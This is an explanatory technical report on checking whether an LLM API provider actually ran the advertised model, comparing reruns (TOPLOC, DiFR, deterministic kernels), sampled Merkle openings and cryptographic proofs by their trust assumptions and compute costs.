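# Checking neural network inference by rerunning it or by cryptographic proof: costs and trust assumptions

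## What is being checked, and by whom?

Verifiable inference is the study of ways to check that a neural network running on someone else's computers produced a given answer. "Inference" means using a network after training. Usually, a customer pays a company, the provider, for access to a particular large language model, sends it a question through an API (an interface through which programs exchange requests and replies), and receives text. The text alone does not show what the provider ran. The provider could have run the advertised model, but it could also have run a smaller one, rounded the advertised model's numbers more coarsely, stopped the computation early, or returned a stored answer to a similar question without running anything.

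### What a provider can save

All of these departures are cheaper for the provider than honest service. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save, including routing requests to an older model when traffic is heavy, storing the model's numbers in 4 or 8 bits after advertising 16 (quantization), skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier turns of a long conversation, and cutting down the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of independent operators, also covers early termination and outright forgery. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider that bills for hidden reasoning can overstate how much there was without changing the answer.

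A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests. This is hard to detect from text because no single response reveals it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes such randomized substitution in its formalization of covert model swaps. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tested for it by measuring how improbable each returned answer was under the claimed model. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was 0.00.

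The rate of substitution varies widely between sellers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) put questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a bird", to 96 endpoints (a given model at a given provider) on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 answered like the advertised model. Of the other four, one sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. Its replies gave its name as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma 4's. Another behaved like the advertised model with reasoning switched off, and two remain unresolved. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, who offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell. Of 24 endpoints at three such resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official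 service and about 37% through the resellers.

Neither count measures how often providers cheat. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. The counts may also miss some departures, since 18 of Parikh's 92 matching endpoints still answered differently from other providers of the same model, and rounding the right weights more coarsely may well leave one-word answers unchanged. Some departures are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely next words, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. Honest providers can therefore also benefit from checking their own output.

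### From prompt to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 5,120 numbers and passes that vector through 64 layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by large tables of numbers called weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the changed vector to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which distinguish one model from another of the same shape. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

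The computer then chooses a token. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "blue", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "clear". The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes "blue" if it falls below 0.5, "grey" if it falls between 0.5 and 0.8, and "clear" otherwise. The number looks random but comes from a generator whose output is determined by a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the same probabilities and seed draws the same number, say 0.62, and gets "grey". A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to choose less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token and needs no seed.

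The provider has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, called prefill. It caches some results for each token so that later tokens can use them without repeating the work, as the textbook chapter *All About Transformer Inference* explains. During decoding, the model must generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The arithmetic is the same in both phases, but according to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill throughput is often three to five times that of decoding, because a chip works more efficiently on many tokens at once.

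That difference matters a good deal for checking. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The provider runs one prefill pass, which yields the first token of the answer, and then 499 decoding steps in sequence. Someone who checks the answer afterwards already has all its tokens and can push the prompt and the answer through the model together, in a single prefill pass over 1,499 positions. (The last token is output and never serves as input.)

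### The statement

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, writes the claim to be checked as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, as a complete sequence of tokens. W is the set of weights, r is the seed, and x is the prompt, including any instructions the provider placed before the customer's words. F is the procedure that computes y from W, x and r. It specifies the arrangement of the layers, the number formats and rounding, and the rules for choosing tokens and for stopping.

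Most of the cheats above substitute a false value for one of these symbols. A smaller model has a different W, skipped layers change F, and a conversation with its early turns missing is a different x. Without the stopping rule, any opening part of a correct answer would also count as correct, so a provider could save money by stopping early. Solberg therefore requires the answer to end with a token that marks the end or at an agreed maximum length.

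A provider that could choose the seed r freely could try many seeds and keep one that gave a short answer, which takes little compute. In Sable, the customer generates a random number, called a nonce, for each request, and the seed is derived from the nonce, the prompt, the model's identity and the settings. A stored answer to an earlier request then no longer matches, unless the temperature is zero, in which case the old answer to the same prompt is still correct and replaying it does no harm. The provider can still refuse to answer until it receives a nonce that gives a favorable seed, so Solberg proposes that customers count refusals.

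A verifier is any party that checks the statement, such as the customer, an auditor, or another operator in a network where strangers run models for one another. The verifier must not take the terms of the statement from the provider. Solberg's verifier gets the model's identity from a public registry, converts the text to tokens itself and supplies its own nonce. It also has to receive any hidden instructions in full. Song lets the provider keep them secret, but they must be fixed in advance, which requires a small piece of cryptography.

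### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights has committed to them, because if it later swaps in other weights, their hash will not match. Cryptographers call this property binding. Many commitments should also be hiding, meaning that the short string reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash does not guarantee this. For example, if the data is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and compare. The usual solution, which Guo and colleagues also describe, is to hash the data together with a random number.

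A single hash over billions of numbers has a practical drawback, because checking one of the numbers means obtaining all of them. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the provider wants to commit to four values a, b, c and d. Writing ‖ for joining two strings end to end, it computes

- h1 = H(a), h2 = H(b), h3 = H(c), h4 = H(d)
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- R = H(h12 ‖ h34)

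and publishes only R, the root. Later a verifier asks for the third value. The provider sends c along with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes c to get h3, joins it to h4 and hashes again to get h34, joins h12 to that, hashes once more, and compares the result with R. It has now checked c without receiving a, b or d. A provider that wanted to pass off some other value in place of c would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

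The number of extra hashes grows only with the height of the tree. In Solberg's system, running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B produces about 600 billion intermediate values. A plain Merkle tree over that many entries would have 40 levels, so opening one entry would take 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. An opening shows the verifier that c has been the third entry since the provider published R, but it doesn't show that c is correct.

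Providers can commit in this way to a model's weights or to the list of intermediate values from a particular run. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) identifies a model by a Merkle root over its weights. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute such a commitment.

### When a check is a good one

Completeness means that honest work passes the check. Soundness is measured by the soundness error, the greatest probability that a false statement passes. Solberg gives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹, for the interactive form of Sable. Checks by random sampling have far larger errors per trial, so they have to be repeated. If one check catches a cheat with probability p, then n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit that recognizes only 1% of the bad responses.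 Each audited request then has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider, and the auditor must check about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of doing so.

A soundness error means little without the exact statement it applies to. Song bounds at 2⁻⁴⁰ the chance that a bad response ever passes during the life of a service, but with the default settings, a response counts as bad only if at least half of the computational work or at least half of the generated tokens broke the rules. A provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every response would pass every time. Song argues that real cheats are cruder, since a request routed to a cheaper model goes wrong everywhere, and mixing two models token by token means keeping both in memory. This is plausible for today's cheats, but it relies on assumptions about providers' motives rather than a mathematical guarantee. Lowering the threshold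 from a half to a tenth raises the number of random samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

Completeness is not trivial, because two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly in their floating-point arithmetic. A check that tolerates these differences also leaves some room for cheating. Even the cautious test in *API-TAIL* flagged one honest endpoint in up to 6.9% of simulated audits.

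### Three ways to check

The most direct method is to rerun the computation. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the answer in one prefill pass, then compares the output with what the provider returned. Karvonen and colleagues find that when both sides use the same fixed seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly, which leaves a provider little room to depart from the agreed computation unnoticed.

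Alternatively, the provider can commit to its intermediate values and open a few of them on request. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider builds a Merkle tree over all the values from the run. The verifier picks one number in the output at random and recomputes it from the values and weights that feed into it. It then does the same for one of those values, and continues back to the prompt. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker and rests partly on experiments showing that runs of a substitute model fail such tests.

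The third method is a proof of inference. The provider, as the prover, does a lot of extra computation to produce a string that convinces a verifier that the committed model gave this output. The verifier does not need to rerun the model or have its weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights stay secret. Wang's proofs have this property, but Solberg's do not. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model.

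Two other approaches fall outside this comparison. Tests such as Parikh's use only the text and need no cooperation from the provider, but they give statistical evidence about a service and cannot verify a particular response. Special hardware can attest to the program it ran, but this shifts trust to the chip's maker, as Song notes.

In practice, the methods differ most in what the verifier must hold. Rerunning requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, so a customer of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot rerun the model. Even public weights take a lot of storage. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, put the storage for running Llama 2-70B at 140 GB, or two bytes for each of 70 billion weights. A verifier that checks random openings needs only the weights along the paths it tests, and one that checks a proof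 needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof.

The verifier bears the cost of rerunning inference, while the provider bears most of the cost of a proof and will presumably pass it on. The natural measure is overhead, the cost of the check divided by the cost of the inference. The same check has a higher overhead for fast prefill than for slow decoding.

The methods also differ in who must be honest. A customer who reruns the model on their own computer has to trust only that computer. If strangers do the reruns, some designs require at least one of them to be honest and others require a majority. Assumptions about the provider differ too. Song allows it to be fully malicious, while Guo and colleagues assume that it cheats only for money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and cannot tell an auditor from an ordinary user.

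Finally, a guarantee may cover each response or only the average over many. Those 3,000 audited requests can show a regulator or a large buyer that a provider often fails to run the computation it promised, but they are of little use to a doctor who depends on one particular answer.

All three methods can show which computation ran, but not whether its answer is true. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, that year is still F(W, x, r), and an honest provider that returns it will pass any check. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of what external tools, such as a web search, feed into the model, and Wang excludes poisoned training data and prompts crafted to mislead. The methods also would not detect a backdoor planted in the weights before the provider committed to them.

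## How can a rerun expose cheating when two honest runs differ?

If a verifier treated every difference between its rerun and the provider's result as cheating, it would accuse honest providers. On ordinary AI hardware, the same model, prompt and settings can give slightly different numbers on two runs, and sometimes different text, because of the way computers add.

### Why the order of addition matters

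Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 = 1234 rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example in Python, where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

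A binary floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The 16-bit format bf16, common for language models, has 7 mantissa bits, which give between two and three decimal digits of precision. The 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits.

Each number that a layer produces is typically a sum of thousands of products. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, splits this sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The program that does this is called a kernel, and how it splits the sum determines the order of addition.

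Two honest runs of the same request can differ because the server processed it in batches of different sizes. A batch is a group of requests from different customers that are processed together, so its size rises and falls with traffic. To keep the whole chip busy, kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches, and a customer's results therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of kernels written by AI, prints code in which the batch size determines the number of pieces. A common explanation is that the pieces are added in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this rarely happens. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, and all the results were identical to the last bit.

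Results also vary with the hardware. NVIDIA's software libraries select different kernels for different GPU types, and the GPUs' tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices fastest, round in undocumented ways that change between generations. Splitting a model across several GPUs also changes the order in which numbers are added.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most of these differences are too small to change which token the computer picks. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens at temperature zero. In bf16, moving from one GPU type to another shifted the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens by a median of 0.063, and at about 1% of positions the gap was smaller than 0.1. These figures imply that the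 chosen token changes at between one position in 500 and one in 200, so a 500-token answer has roughly a 60% to 90% chance of at least one change. Consistent with this, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, received a different answer on at least one pair of three NVIDIA GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100.

After a flip, the model continues from different text, so all the later tokens can change too. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Reasoning models are especially affected, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), because an early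 rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

A verifier would therefore learn very little by writing its own answer and comparing the two texts. Comparing hashes of hidden states is no better, since one changed bit gives an entirely different hash. The prefill pass solves the problem with comparing texts, because the verifier feeds in the provider's own tokens, so a flipped token produces one mismatch instead of hundreds. The verifier still has to decide whether the differences at each position are small enough to come from rounding.

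### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

One solution is to compare hidden states and tolerate small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records part of the final layer's hidden states while generating the answer. Recording them in full would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. TOPLOC takes one hidden state in every 32 tokens and keeps only its 128 largest values.

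Large values are also the most reproducible. The worst rounding errors arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel, leaving a small remainder that is mostly error. At the 2,048th token in 2,000 test answers, 99.5% of the exponents among the 128 largest values matched exactly between generation and checking, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096 values.

The record must give the 128 values and their positions, which would take 768 bytes if stored directly. Ong and colleagues compress it with a polynomial. Suppose the value at position 2 is 5 and the value at position 7 is 15. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send the coefficients 2 and 1 instead of four numbers. Similarly, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients, which take 256 bytes at two bytes each. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a number m, so the polynomial adds no rounding error.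 Including m brings the record to 258 bytes.

The verifier runs its prefill pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At positions also in the provider's list, the polynomial returns the provider's value. Elsewhere it returns an arbitrary number, which will usually count as a mismatch. For bf16, the verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it also compares the mantissas, which run from 0 to 127, and rejects the answer if their mean difference is above 10 or their median difference is above 8.

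Ong and colleagues tested these limits on three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, using A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three implementations of attention (the step that mixes in earlier tokens). Honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while using a different model caused at least 125. Hidden additions to the prompt were harder to detect, but even a short instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. The test raised no false alarms and missed none of these changes. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in these same honest runs. The gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring.

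The method is less reliable for subtler changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and minor prompt edits to be much harder to catch. They also warn that a dishonest customer could search for prompts that cause many cancellations, to make an honest provider fail the check.

A more basic limitation is that the record doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, then run the advertised model over the finished text in one prefill pass to obtain a valid record. It still has to run that pass, but it avoids slow decoding on the advertised model.

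### Token-DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. Their method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), needs nothing from the provider except its tokens and the sampling seed. It relies on a way of sampling that many inference programs use in place of the single random number described earlier. The program draws a separate random number for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's score and takes the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, called Gumbel noise, this selects each token with exactly its intended probability. In symbols, the total for token i is

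zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, known as its logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. Both sides compute the same noise from the same seed, so their totals can differ only if their logits do.

The verifier works out which token t̂ it would have chosen and compares its total with that of the provider's token t*:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.5 for "blue", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "clear". Their natural logarithms, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, can serve as logits. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.10, 0.59 and −0.20, the totals are −0.59, −0.61 and −1.81, and the verifier picks "blue". If the provider returned "grey", δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "clear", δ is 1.22, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

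Some settings exclude improbable tokens, and δ would be infinite for an excluded token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap δ and average it over a batch, which here means a set of tokens that the verifier scores together. The choice of cap can change the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy by more than a factor of five.

The experiments tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. The reference was the inference program vLLM running in bf16 on one H200 GPU. The honest variants used A100s, four GPUs at once, or Hugging Face's program instead of vLLM. The dishonest or faulty variants included 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a wrong seed.

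Karvonen and colleagues report the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of cheating caught against the share of honest work flagged. It has a simple meaning. Pick one honest batch and one cheating batch at random, and the AUC is the probability that the cheating batch has the higher score. A coin flip would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. An ordinary AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest work, so Karvonen and colleagues also give a version restricted to thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. These are their figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

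| Method | Deviation | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC at ≤1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.9776 | 0.7915 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 300 | 0.9218 | 0.5866 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 3,000 | 0.9976 | 0.9302 |
| Token-DiFR | temperature 1.1 | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
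| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 2 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

The main result, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is thus somewhat less impressive for a verifier that can tolerate few false alarms. Such a verifier would want closer to 1,000 tokens, at which both measures reach 1.0000. The method needs this many because most tokens provide no evidence of cheating. Even with 4-bit weights, 93% of the tokens matched the verifier's own choices.

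The shared seed makes cheating harder to disguise. A simpler test measures only how improbable the provider's tokens are under the correct model. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as improbable as the honest model's, this test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the substitution.

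### Activation-DiFR: compressed hidden states

Activation-DiFR gets more evidence from each token by comparing hidden states. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has only a few rows, for example 8. The provider multiplies its hidden state a by P and sends the resulting short vector, Pa. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state â and measures the distance between the two vectors, ‖Pa − Pâ‖. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random projections approximately preserve distances, so hidden states that are far apart usually remain far apart after compression.

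With this method, every token contributes a measurement, even when the provider and verifier chose the same token, so two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. It detects an 8-bit cache as accurately as TOPLOC while sending 25% to 75% less data. In the hardest case, with the provider on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

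Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR does not check sampling. A cheat can produce valid vectors by running the correct model over a finished answer in one prefill pass, which takes less compute than decoding. Karvonen and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they argue that a cheat would save no compute because it would still have to run the correct model. They recommend using both DiFR methods together for critical applications, which would close this gap.

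### What a threshold lets through

All these tests compare a score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest providers. Even a false alarm rate of 1% can be too high when cheating is rare. If a verifier checks 10,000 batches, ten of them dishonest, and catches all ten, it will also flag about 100 honest ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged batches will be honest. The verifier could check more tokens from a flagged provider before accusing it.

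The threshold also depends on which set-ups the verifier accepts as honest, because it must allow for the noisiest of them. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with Hugging Face's program, the average δ was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights under vLLM, so a threshold that accepted the honest runs would also have accepted the 4-bit weights. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model and concluded that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. Even without those runs, pooling the other honest set-ups hid the change of temperature and a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both became detectable within a few thousand tokens when provider and verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and program. Counting only the rare large values of δ in the average also made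 the bug detectable.

A rerun generally can't catch cheating that changes the numbers about as much as an honest change of hardware or software does. Slightly coarser rounding and light fine-tuning are the most likely examples. Averaging can also hide changes that affect only a few tokens, so a provider that knows the threshold could degrade a small part of its service and stay under the limit.

There is also no proof of how much damage a cheater can do while staying within the tolerance. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on sampled proofs, points out that two recent methods for checking approximate arithmetic have no theorem for how the small errors permitted at individual steps combine across a whole language model. The thresholds in TOPLOC and DiFR, like the tolerance test in VeriLLM, are based on experiments with particular cheats, so they do not give a soundness error that covers every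 possible cheat.

### Removing the differences

The alternative is to make honest runs bit-for-bit identical. The verifier then needs no threshold and can detect any change that alters even one recorded bit.

The first step is to stop the batch from affecting the result. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order. For attention, the usual kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, then use a different number of pieces when the batch changes. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so the same tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimize the code.

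*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete service built on this principle. Each request specifies the GPU type, driver version, exact software package, rules for choosing tokens and seed. The service's kernels add numbers in a fixed order and avoid operations whose order depends on timing. The provider signs a hash of its output, and a verifier can rerun the request and compare hashes. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some remaining differences to faulty memory chips, so they now require error-correcting memory.

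In one experiment, researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, for a total of 10,000 runs, and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens each time. Every hash matched. The results also stayed the same when they varied the batch size by 20% in either direction and ran other jobs on the same GPUs. This is good evidence that reruns will match in a controlled service, although load varies much more on public servers. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100.

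In the reported tests, the fixed-order kernels reached 95% to 99% of the throughput of NVIDIA's standard routines, and complete inference took about 1.8% longer. Thinking Machines had a much larger slowdown, but the two teams used different inference programs and workloads, so the figures do not show which method is more efficient.

However, exact matching makes the rerun slower. EigenAI's verifiers regenerate the whole answer token by token. To use the faster prefill pass, they would need kernels that give the same bits in prefill as in decoding. Thinking Machines designed its attention kernel to do this.

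Every verifier in EigenAI also needs the same type of GPU as the provider. Two other projects try to remove this restriction. Cooper and colleagues avoid the tensor cores and use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard. The layers that multiply by weights then gave identical bits on all three GPU types they tested. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one answer still differed, because of an attention kernel they had not replaced. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out by experiment how NVIDIA's tensor cores round and in what order they add. An auditor can therefore reproduce the matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without a GPU, but Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about tenfold.

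### What the verifier must hold

All of these reruns need the weights, so they suit developers who check their own services and customers who check open models.

The verifier also needs the full prompt, exactly as the model received it. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, using about 500,000 tokens from each. The outputs from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with their advertised precisions. The other three providers diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template that placed different instructions before the customer's words. That probably explains much of their divergence, so their scores are not evidence that they used cheaper computation.

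To check sampled tokens, the verifier also needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. At temperature zero it doesn't need the seed, which is why Karvonen and colleagues could test public services without their cooperation. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR work without the sampling seed if the provider recorded its activations when it produced the answer.

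Some ways of speeding up inference increase the information a verifier needs. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. A verifier would need both models and a log of how each token was produced. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but have not tested it.

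## How much does rerunning cost compared with the original inference?

Published estimates put the cost of a rerun at about 1% of the original inference. *VeriLLM* gives that figure for its own checks, and *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), an account of training a model on volunteers' computers, describes audits that run up to 100 times faster than generation. The 1% figure is about right for a server that handles one request at a time and writes long answers to short prompts. On a server that handles 32 requests together, a rerun can cost from a third to over half as much as the original inference.

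### Why checking is faster than writing

A GPU keeps a model's weights in its main memory and has to move them to a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units before using them. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion weights, which take 32.5 GB at one byte each. To decode each token for one customer, the GPU has to move nearly all of them again, and it uses each for one multiplication and one addition. Ong and colleagues explain that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

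In a verifier's prefill pass, the GPU loads the weights one layer at a time and applies each layer to the whole prompt and answer. A mask keeps each position from using later tokens, so the hidden states match those from decoding, apart from rounding. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 512, the GPU uses each weight it loads for about 4,600 positions, compared with one in decoding. The arithmetic per token is about the same, so the saving comes from loading the weights far less often.

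*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chips, expresses this limit with a formula called the roofline model:

speed ≤ min(P, B · I)

P is the most operations per second the chip can do, B is the number of bytes per second it can read from memory, and I is the number of operations the program does per byte read. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, it must do at least 500 operations per byte. Decoding for one customer takes only 2 operations per byte, so the chip runs at 0.4% of its capacity. Decoding for 32 customers at once uses each weight 32 times per read, which raises this to 64 operations per byte, or about 13% of capacity. The verifier's prefill pass does over 9,000 operations per byte, so it runs at full speed. In this example, prefill is 250 times as fast per token as decoding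 for one customer, but only about 8 times as fast as decoding for 32.

Larger batches would narrow the gap further but not close it, because each request has its own cache of earlier tokens, which the GPU must reread at every decoding step. According to the review, memory therefore limits the attention part of decoding at any batch size, and in long conversations the cache can take up more space than the weights.

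The verifier's pass also yields the probability of every token in the answer, so some further checks need almost no extra compute. Jaghouar and colleagues reject an answer as having stopped too early if the model gave its end marker a probability of 0.1 or less. They also look for the pattern in the probabilities that appears when a small model writes the text and the large model only processes it afterwards, a substitution that TOPLOC alone would miss.

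### Where the 1% comes from

*VeriLLM* derives its figure from the ratio

T_prompt / (T_prompt + T_output) = 0.01

The formula's numerator covers only the prompt, but VeriLLM's verifiers process both the prompt and the answer. If T means the number of tokens, the formula fits a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 9,900, but the verifier processes all 10,000. If T means time, the formula omits the time the verifier spends processing those 9,900 answer tokens, which is nearly all of its work.

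*VeriLLM* reports a measurement that is better evidence than the formula. For a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's prefill took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6% as long. The paper's accompanying text gives 0.78% instead. The formula would give 80% for these token counts.

The total work of checking may exceed even 2.6% of the inference. VeriLLM divides the model into slices of consecutive layers and places them on different machines. The slices run one after another during decoding, but they can run in parallel during checking because the provider's logged hidden states supply each slice's input. With L equal slices, checking takes about 1/L as long as a full prefill, but the total work is the same. If the 33 milliseconds came from four slices running in parallel, the verifiers together used 132 milliseconds of GPU time, or about 10% of the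 inference.

### One request or 32

Solberg timed Qwen2.5-32B on a single GPU with 4,096-token prompts and 512-token answers, first with one request and then with 32 at once. The tests covered Solberg's own serving program, which runs an 8-bit integer version of the model, and SGLang, a widely used production program, which ran it in 8-bit and 16-bit floating point.

With one request, Solberg's program took 1.24 seconds to process the prompt and produce the first token. It decoded the other 511 tokens at 27.5 per second, which took 18.6 seconds, for a total of 19.8 seconds. A rerun prefills the prompt and output together, which is 4,608 tokens instead of 4,096. Scaling the prefill time in proportion gives 1.4 seconds, or 7% of the original inference time.

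With 32 requests, the program needed 38.8 seconds to process all the prompts. It then decoded at 428.5 tokens per second across the batch, which took another 38.2 seconds. Rerunning all 32 requests would take about 43.7 seconds, or 57% of the 77-second total. The same calculation for all the tests gives:

| Program | Requests at once | GPU time per request | GPU time per rerun | Rerun as share of inference |
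|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's, 8-bit | 1 | 19.8 s | 1.4 s | 7% |
| Solberg's, 8-bit | 32 | 2.4 s | 1.4 s | 57% |
| SGLang, 8-bit | 1 | 20.7 s | 0.52 s | 2.5% |
| SGLang, 8-bit | 32 | 1.4 s | 0.51 s | 37% |
| SGLang, 16-bit | 1 | 25.1 s | 0.81 s | 3% |
| SGLang, 16-bit | 32 | 2.6 s | 0.82 s | 31% |

The rerun takes about the same chip time per request at both loads. It rises as a fraction of the original inference because batching cuts the original's chip time per request by a factor of 8 to 15, while the rerun's prefill already keeps the chip busy and gains almost nothing from batching.

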